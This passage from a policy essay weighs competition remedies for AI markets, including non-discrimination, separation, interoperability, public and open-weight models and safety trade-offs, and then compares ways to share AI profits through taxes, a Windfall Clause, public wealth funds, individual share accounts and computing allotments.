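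A non-discrimination rule for a frontier model would have to cover version, release date and speed as well as price. If the developer's own legal tool gets a new model in March and rival tools get it in September, equal prices won't help the rivals much. An inspector could send the same requests through the developer's product and a rival's account, then compare the answers and how long they took.

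Equal treatment can also raise prices. In the earlier example based on Rey and Tirole's work, a developer's secret deals kept the price below the monopoly level. A rule forcing the developer to publish its terms and offer them to everyone would end those deals, and the price could rise to the monopoly level. The rule would then protect application companies at their users' expense. Officials should be more cautious about such a rule where large customers already win discounts and pass them on.

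Separation goes further, because a developer with no applications of its own has little reason to mistreat other companies' applications. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced, partly because railways that owned coal mines could put independent mines at a disadvantage.

How much separation harms customers depends on how many applications compete. If splitting a company creates one monopoly that supplies another, each adds its own margin and the price rises. If many application companies compete instead, customers lose only the savings that came from designing the model and the application together. Separation is therefore least risky where many independent applications already exist, as in programming.

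A rule separating AI models from the applications built on them would be difficult to enforce, because a developer could move an application's features into the model. Once a model can search case law and draft a contract by itself, it's hard to say where the model ends and the legal software begins. Telephone regulators could use the connection point at a customer's home as the boundary between the network and the equipment, but AI has no similarly clear boundary.

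### Giving customers somewhere else to go

Interoperability, the ability of different companies' products to work together, makes it cheaper to leave a supplier. In the hospital example, suppose standard connections cut the cost of moving to a rival's model from $300,000 to $90,000. The most the supplier could overcharge would then fall from $100,000 to $30,000 a year. If the connections also cut the time needed to move from four months to one, a sudden withdrawal would cost about $156,000 in doctors' time instead of $625,000.

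The Commission's review found that more than 40 companies, most of them small or medium-sized, had started using the DMA's new ways to transfer data. But a study for the Commission found limited demand for connecting rival social networks. The review covers only two years, the Commission was assessing its own law, and the number of companies doesn't show how much their customers gained. Interoperability also gives more programs access to private data, so it needs security checks, which a dominant supplier can use as an excuse for delay.

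A government can also provide an alternative itself. In the town with one bridge, a public ferry that charged $1.50 would keep the toll near $1.50 even if hardly anyone took the ferry. An official who judged the ferry by passenger numbers might close it, and the toll would go back up to $5.

A public AI model limits prices only for work it can do well. In September 2025, the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters that was well behind the frontier. A model like this might translate letters for a hospital, but it wouldn't help a drug company that needs the best model available. Keeping a public model at the frontier would probably cost billions of dollars a year while private developers kept improving theirs. A cheaper option is to buy computing power and run the best existing open-weight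 models for schools, hospitals and small businesses.

Public provision, however, makes the government a gatekeeper too. If a minister can decide who uses the public model, a newspaper that criticises the government may feel safer with a private supplier. A legal right of access and an independent board would make it harder for ministers to shut out critics.

Open-weight release gives customers more lasting protection, because a developer can't take back copies that customers already have. A government can encourage it by making release a condition of public funding or computing. Forcing a company to release a model it funded itself would be a far bigger step, since the company would permanently lose the exclusive control that helps it recover its costs.

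Open weights also leave customers dependent on chips. Bologa reports that ten civil society organisations asked European authorities to investigate the Hugging Face deal and warned that Nvidia could replace dependence on models with dependence on its hardware.

### Whether safety requires fewer developers

Increasing the number of suppliers may create a security risk in AI that it doesn't create in most industries. A frontier model may help someone attack a computer network or develop a biological weapon. A developer that sells access through an API can watch for misuse and close accounts. Once it publishes the model's parameters, it loses that control, and people with enough skill can remove the safeguards.

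Fewer developers may also be easier to oversee. If each developer has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is about 3% with three developers and 26% with thirty. But the risk per developer could rise if competition makes companies rush their testing, or fall if customers can abandon a careless developer.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, and Drago and Laine reply that restriction itself concentrates power, because whoever decides who may use the best models has power over everyone else, even if the restriction began as a sincere safety measure. Drago and Laine would rather strengthen society's defences against misuse and then spread AI widely. This is a good answer for dangers that defenders can keep up with, such as many software flaws, but it is less reassuring about a new biological weapon for which nobody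 has a vaccine.

The June export controls give each side some support. The US government was able to stop the use of Fable 5 within hours because one company controlled it, which would have been extremely valuable if the model had been as dangerous as officials feared. But officials then chose which organisations could use Mythos 5 without explaining how they chose, and critics of restriction worry about this kind of power.

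Restricting a model's release mostly delays access to its dangerous abilities. If open-weight models are six months behind, keeping a new model closed delays wide access to its abilities by about six months. Defenders can use that time to fix software or prepare for attacks, but if they don't, the delay achieves much less. An official should ask what a release would add to what attackers can already get, and who will use the delay to prepare. If a model has a new and dangerous ability, this reasoning favours temporarily restricting its release to a limited group, but it doesn't justify permanently limiting the number of developers.

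Safety rules can also unintentionally reduce competition. If every frontier developer had to spend $20 million a year on outside evaluations, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, but 20% of the revenue of a company that brings in $100 million a year. Applying the rule only to the most capable models would spare most small developers. Public money for evaluations could help a small developer that does reach the frontier.

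Competition law can also hinder safety, because an agreement between rivals to delay a dangerous model could look like an illegal cartel. A senior US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Clear guidance would let rivals share test results or warn one another about attacks without allowing them to coordinate prices.

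### The case for waiting

More broadly, ICLE argues against early intervention because regulators can't predict how such a fast-moving market will develop. ICLE's Geoffrey Manne and Dirk Auer argued in 2024 that OpenAI's success cast doubt on the idea that companies with the most data, such as Google and Meta, would automatically win. A mistaken rule can also do hidden damage, because nobody sees the products that companies decide not to develop.

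The technology industry makes a similar case. In June 2026, Peters, writing for CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, urged the EU to rely on ordinary competition law, which acts after a company has behaved badly (*Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous ‘Taxonomy Trap’*, 2026). The same month, Euronews pointed to delayed features and unclear benefits from the DMA (*The EU’s DMA*, 2026).

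For AI models, much of the evidence supports waiting. The leader has changed often, prices have fallen and many customers can switch. Rules written in 2023 to deal with GPT-4's lead would have been out of date by the end of 2024. The WhatsApp order also shows that ordinary competition law can produce a result within months when a case is urgent.

The argument is much weaker for chips and cloud computing, where the same companies have led for years. Ordinary competition cases can also take many years. The Commission began investigating Google's treatment of rival shopping services in 2010, fined the company in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. In its review of the DMA, the Commission argues that achieving the same benefits case by case would have taken longer and cost more. It has an interest in defending the law, but the Google case supports its claim about time.

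Waiting for harm to appear is especially risky with mergers, because wrongly approving one can be harder to correct than wrongly blocking it. If the authorities wrongly block Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, the companies can still work together under a contract and propose a merger later. If the authorities wrongly approve it, Nvidia may combine the two companies' staff and software so thoroughly that separating them takes years.

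Ordering a developer to give up its applications would also be hard to reverse, so a government has good reason to wait until one developer has kept its lead through several generations of models. In the meantime, it can use measures that do little harm even if competition stays strong. For example, it could require developers to give four months' notice before withdrawing a model from an essential service, except in an emergency. This would give customers time to move and would be a small burden on a developer with no plans to leave. The government could also make public bodies test a second supplier.

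If one developer gains a lasting lead, access rules won't stop it from charging a monopoly price. A government would then have to regulate both usage fees and access fees, or accept the high profits and give the public a claim on them, perhaps through public shareholdings.

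## Choosing measures that spread ownership and income

A government can give everyone a share of AI profits without giving them a say over AI. If the owner of a town's only bridge had to divide half of every toll among the residents, the residents would have more money, but the owner could still refuse to let the local newspaper's van cross. Trammell and Patel argue that, in a fully automated economy, taxing what rich people earn or spend would spread income, but only redistributing capital itself would spread the power that comes with owning it.

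Control can also come without income. The US government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto some of the company's decisions but pays it no part of the profits.

| Measure | Who could reverse it | Who votes the shares | What people in countries without AI companies receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on profits or capital | The next legislature | The present owners | Nothing, unless their own government can tax AI sales |
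| Windfall Clause | The company, unless an outsider can enforce the promise | The present owners | A share, if the promise covers them |
| Public fund | The legislature, by changing the payout or selling the shares | The fund's managers, or nobody if the shares have no votes | Nothing, unless their government buys shares |
| Shares for individuals | Hard to take back, but people can sell them | Each person, or a fund manager | Nothing, unless the scheme includes them |
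| Computing capacity for individuals | Whoever supplies or pays for it | The present owners | Nothing, unless the scheme includes them |

### Taxing those who gain

At first, AI profits may be too small for a tax on them to compensate workers who lose pay to AI. The table below extends the earlier example from Jackson and Kanik, in which a monopolist sells AI and the economy's total output before AI is 100. In each column, one complementary worker builds enough AI to replace a different number of substitutable workers.

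| | 2 workers | 4 workers | 10 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay lost by substitutable workers | 8 | 15 | 24 |
| Monopolist's profit | 3 | 12 | 32 |
| Pay gained by complementary workers | 10 | 22 | 47 |

In the first two columns, even a 100% tax on profits wouldn't cover the lost pay, so the government would also have to tax the complementary workers. Profits equal the lost pay when one builder's AI does the work of about 5.9 people. In the last column, a 75% tax on profits would cover the lost pay. A tax on complementary workers alone would be enough in all three columns, because they gain more than the other workers lose.

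The tax on complementary workers need not keep rising as AI improves. If AI companies compete, keeping substitutable workers at their old pay requires a 25% tax on complementary workers when one builder's AI does the work of four people, but only 9% when it does the work of 100. Sharing all pay equally would require a 37.5% tax in the first case and 49.5% in the second. A government therefore has to decide whether to protect people from loss or give them an equal share of the gain.

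Jackson and Kanik assume that taxes don't change how much people work, but heavily taxed engineers might work less or move abroad. The same reasoning applies to owners of scarce chips, land or power supplies, who may gain from AI without having a monopoly. A tax on only AI developers' profits would miss those gains.

### Taxing capital everywhere

Trammell and Patel propose a tax on capital with higher rates for larger fortunes. They accept that it would discourage saving and slow growth. They would tax large inheritances especially heavily, because people tend to care less about money they leave to heirs than about money they will spend themselves, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing other capital.

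Proponents of the tax want it to be global because capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. The low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one in about a decade if machines earn 5% a year, and in less than a year if they earn 100%.

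Albrecht replies that even a perfectly coordinated global tax could hurt workers, because people can avoid it by saving less. In the earlier example with 30% depreciation, investors built machines until the yearly return fell to 34% of a machine's price, which left them 4% after depreciation. If a government takes half of that 4%, they will invest only where machines earn 38%. Capital per worker ends up about 40% lower, and wages 13% lower. A worker who would have earned $108,000 without the tax earns $94,000 with it. The tax raises only about $11,000 per worker, so workers would be worse off even if they received all of it.

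This result depends on savers refusing to accept less than 4%. If very rich people would save nearly as much at 2%, most of the machines would still get built and their owners would bear most of the tax. The result also matters less once wages are a tiny part of income, the case Trammell and Patel consider. Albrecht's objection is strongest for the decades before then, when most people still live on their wages.

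A government can avoid much of the problem by taxing only profits above an ordinary return. One way is to let companies deduct the full cost of an investment in the year they make it. With a 30% tax, a company that spends $100 on machines saves $30 in tax, so it puts in only $70 of its own money. The government later takes 30% of what the machines earn, which leaves the company with the same percentage return on its $70 as it would have earned on $100 without the tax. Profits above an ordinary return are still taxed.

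Trammell and Patel argue that democracies may find it easier to tax capital after full automation than now, because they would no longer need high pay to encourage hard work. But if the people in power also had less reason to share, the public would need to keep enough votes to pass and defend such a tax.

### Promising to share before the profits arrive

In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. The best time to ask for this promise is before anyone knows which company will earn such profits, because making it costs a company little when it will probably never have to pay.

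The amount owed would depend on the company's profits as a share of world output. Suppose a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If world output is $120 trillion and one company makes $2 trillion in profit, it owes about $171 billion, or roughly $21 per person worldwide. If ten companies make $200 billion each, they owe only $8 billion in total, or about $1 per person. The clause therefore insures against one company capturing nearly all the profits, but it would do little about large profits spread across an industry.

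No major AI company is known to have adopted a Windfall Clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns and promised any profit above the caps to its nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money. OpenAI dropped the caps when it reorganised in 2025, and the nonprofit received shares instead. Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their own wealth, but those pledges don't bind the company's other shareholders.

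OpenAI's change of plan shows why someone outside the company needs the right to enforce the promise. A clause could let a named charity or international body sue if the company failed to pay. It would also have to cover subsidiaries and buyers of the company's technology, or the company could earn its windfall elsewhere.

### Putting shares in a public fund

A public fund gives people a lasting claim on profits, and possibly votes as well. The US government can acquire a stake in a company quickly. *Wind of change*, by betterthanrandom, describes how in August 2025 the government converted $8.9 billion of grants it had already promised Intel into about 10% of the chip maker. The deal needed no new legislation, so the government could also end it without legislation. The government took no seat on the board, and the shares later rose to almost six times what it had paid.

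OpenAI first suggested a public stake in AI companies to the Trump administration in 2025. Its policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. According to The Decoder, the fund would invest in both AI companies and the wider economy, and OpenAI acknowledged that the gains might otherwise concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* criticised the proposal for relying on "vague mechanisms".

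How the fund gets its shares matters most. If it buys them at the market price, the current owners lose nothing, and the public can expect only an ordinary return unless AI does better than investors already expect. If companies give the fund shares for free, the public gains at the owners' expense.

Senator Bernie Sanders chose the second approach. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), would take half the shares of every company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from large AI models, AI data centres, their equipment or advanced robotics. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 new ones for the fund. Whenever it issued more shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number.

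The fund would receive half of each class of shares, so dual-class shares wouldn't protect a founder's majority. In the earlier example of a company with ten ten-vote shares and 90 one-vote shares, the fund would get 190 of 380 votes. If it received 100 one-vote shares instead, it would have only 100 of 290, or 34%. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any proposal that needed a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass its own.

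Seven commissioners would cast these votes. The president would appoint them from lists drawn up by the leaders of both houses of Congress, and could dismiss them only for misconduct or neglect. No more than four could come from one party. The commissioners would publish their votes and appoint representatives to the companies' boards, who could put workers' welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit. Sanders said in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* that the public could then "say no to some of their harmful projects".

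This would be real control, but whoever held it could misuse it. American Action Forum, a centre-right research group, warns that companies might use their government directors to win contracts or keep out new competitors. It also points out that representatives with the same goals would sit on the boards of rival companies. The bill forbids them to coordinate the rivals' behaviour, but violations would be hard to prove.

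Even a public fund without voting rights could weaken regulation. Suppose it owns 10% of companies that make $2 trillion a year in profit, and more competition would cut that profit to $500 billion. Customers could save $1.5 trillion a year, but the fund would lose $150 billion, and a finance minister might notice that loss first. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may want a public stake partly as insurance against regulation. Keeping the fund separate from competition and safety agencies would reduce this risk, although legislators who relied on the money would still control those agencies' budgets.

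The other proposals were much smaller. Industry supporters talked about stakes of 1 to 5%, Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported in June. The president welcomed the idea that month. OpenAI then suggested 5%, but wanted other laboratories to give the same. Google, Meta and Anthropic hadn't said they would, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. Sanders's bill was still in committee in August.

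### How much each person would get

Suppose a public fund owns 10% of AI companies that together make $2 trillion a year in profit and pay all of it out. The fund would receive $200 billion a year, or about $588 for each of 340 million Americans. A poor family of four would get about $2,350, which would help but wouldn't replace anyone's salary.

If profits were ten times larger, at $20 trillion, each person would get about $5,882. But that is roughly two thirds of what the American economy now produces in a year, so profits that large would require an enormous increase in output, very large sales abroad, or a big shift of income away from workers. Many people could therefore lose more in wages than they gained from a dividend that looks generous by today's standards.

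Companies also rarely pay out all their profits. If they paid out a quarter and reinvested the rest, the first dividend would be $147, although the fund's shares should become more valuable. Sanders's bill would instead allow Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion, so 5% would be $350 billion, or just over $1,000 a person. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends to cover that spending, unless the fund sold shares.

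Congress would also have to approve the spending every year. Such payments can vary widely. Alaska's dividend, paid to residents from a fund built on oil money, was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025. The state's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, which the legislature can cut when it needs money for something else.

A tax may yield much less than a stake if companies book their profits abroad. A shareholder in the parent company has a claim on its worldwide profits, while a tax may cover only those booked at home. The table shows the yearly payment per American if companies book 70% of their profits abroad.

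| Yearly AI profits | 10% stake in the parent companies | 10% tax on profits booked at home |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | $588 | $176 |
| $20 trillion | $5,882 | $1,765 |

A stake in an American subsidiary would have the same weakness as the tax, because the company could move the subsidiary's profits elsewhere.

### Giving shares or computing to individuals

A legislature would find it harder to take back shares that people already owned. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured putting AI companies' shares into individual accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a national fund, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*. The administration hadn't decided.

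The US government could use existing accounts to spread ownership of AI companies. A 2025 law created "Trump accounts" for children, which invest in American shares, and gives $1,000 to each American child born from 2025 to 2028. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that OpenAI's shares could go into these accounts. Anthropic has proposed universal capital accounts, also meant to give people a stake before the profits arrive. An account only for children would not help a 50-year-old bookkeeper who lost work to AI, so who receives a stake matters as much as its size.

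People can sell shares they own individually, which is useful in an emergency but can undo the distribution. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply because they needed cash or didn't know what the shares were worth, and ownership soon became concentrated. Banning sales for the first ten or twenty years would prevent this but would also keep the money from people who needed it sooner.

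Individual ownership also spreads votes very thinly. If 340 million people each held an equal part of a 10% stake, none of them would have any influence alone. A fund manager would probably vote on their behalf. A scheme could let account holders choose among several voting policies, so that someone worried about military uses of AI, for example, could give their votes to a manager who shared that concern. A founder with a majority of the votes could still outvote them all.

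Another possibility is to give people computing capacity. In 2024 Sam Altman suggested giving everyone a slice of the computing behind a future model, which they could use, sell or donate. This would help someone who wanted to start a business but couldn't afford AI. It would not give people much income unless the total capacity were huge. If a scheme set aside 500,000 chips for 340 million Americans, about 680 people would share each chip. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, each person's share would be worth about $26 a year.

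That value would change with the price of computing. A right to a fixed number of tokens could soon be almost worthless if prices kept falling, while a right to a fixed share of capacity would provide more computing as companies built more data centres. Holders would have the most freedom if they could run any model, including an open-weight one, instead of having to use one developer's API.

### When the owners are in another country

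None of the American proposals would pay people in countries without AI companies. If everyone in the world equally shared a 10% stake in $2 trillion of annual profits, each person would get about $24 a year. That could matter to someone living on $2 a day, but Trammell and Patel consider large-scale redistribution between countries even less likely than a global capital tax.

Governments can instead buy shares in AI companies. Norway's oil fund, which invests only abroad, owns about 1.5% of all shares in the world's listed companies. Buying AI shares is useful insurance because they should do well if AI companies make unexpectedly large profits at the expense of a country's workers. On average, though, shares bought at market prices don't bring a windfall. Poor countries may need this insurance most, but they can afford little of it.

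A country can also tax AI companies' local business. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, a June 2026 computer simulation, compares ways to do this in an economy like Britain's that imports its AI. It assumes a foreign owner charges a markup worth about 13% of the country's output. The local business pays this to its parent company as a licence fee, which it can deduct from its taxable profit, so ordinary corporate tax raises almost nothing. The owner spends the money on local assets.

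| Policy | Yearly revenue as share of output | Country's capital in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| No AI tax | 0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on robots' income | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

In a country with output of $50,000 per person, the levy on AI revenue would raise $1,850 per person. A company couldn't reduce the levy by moving its servers abroad, because the levy depends on where its customers are. But it could still book some of its revenue through another country. When the simulation includes this, tax revenue from a broader package of taxes falls from 7.6% of output to 5.3%.

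These figures show which taxes can reach the money, but they don't predict how much any country will collect. The 13% is an assumption about a mature market. If the owner spent its fees on imported goods instead of local assets, foreign ownership would fall towards zero, but the country would have less capital and lower output. If the owner responded to the levy by offering less AI, output could fall by about a fifth. A fixed tax per token would also become a larger share of the price as prices fell. Ten cents on a $1 service is a 10% tax, but it doubles the bill if the price falls to 10 cents.

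Different taxes work best in the simulation when the owners live in the country, because a wealth tax can then reach the people who receive the profits. The United States could therefore use one where Britain could not. In the simulation, competition can also reduce foreign ownership as effectively as a tax, but it does so by removing the profits that a tax would collect. A country that imports AI might therefore do better by supporting open-weight models, which keep prices low for its hospitals and businesses, than by taxing a monopoly to pay its residents a dividend, although the tax becomes more valuable if the monopoly lasts anyway.

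A levy on AI revenue may also depend on the consent of the country where the AI companies are based. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies' digital revenue, and Canada dropped the tax a day before the first payments were due.
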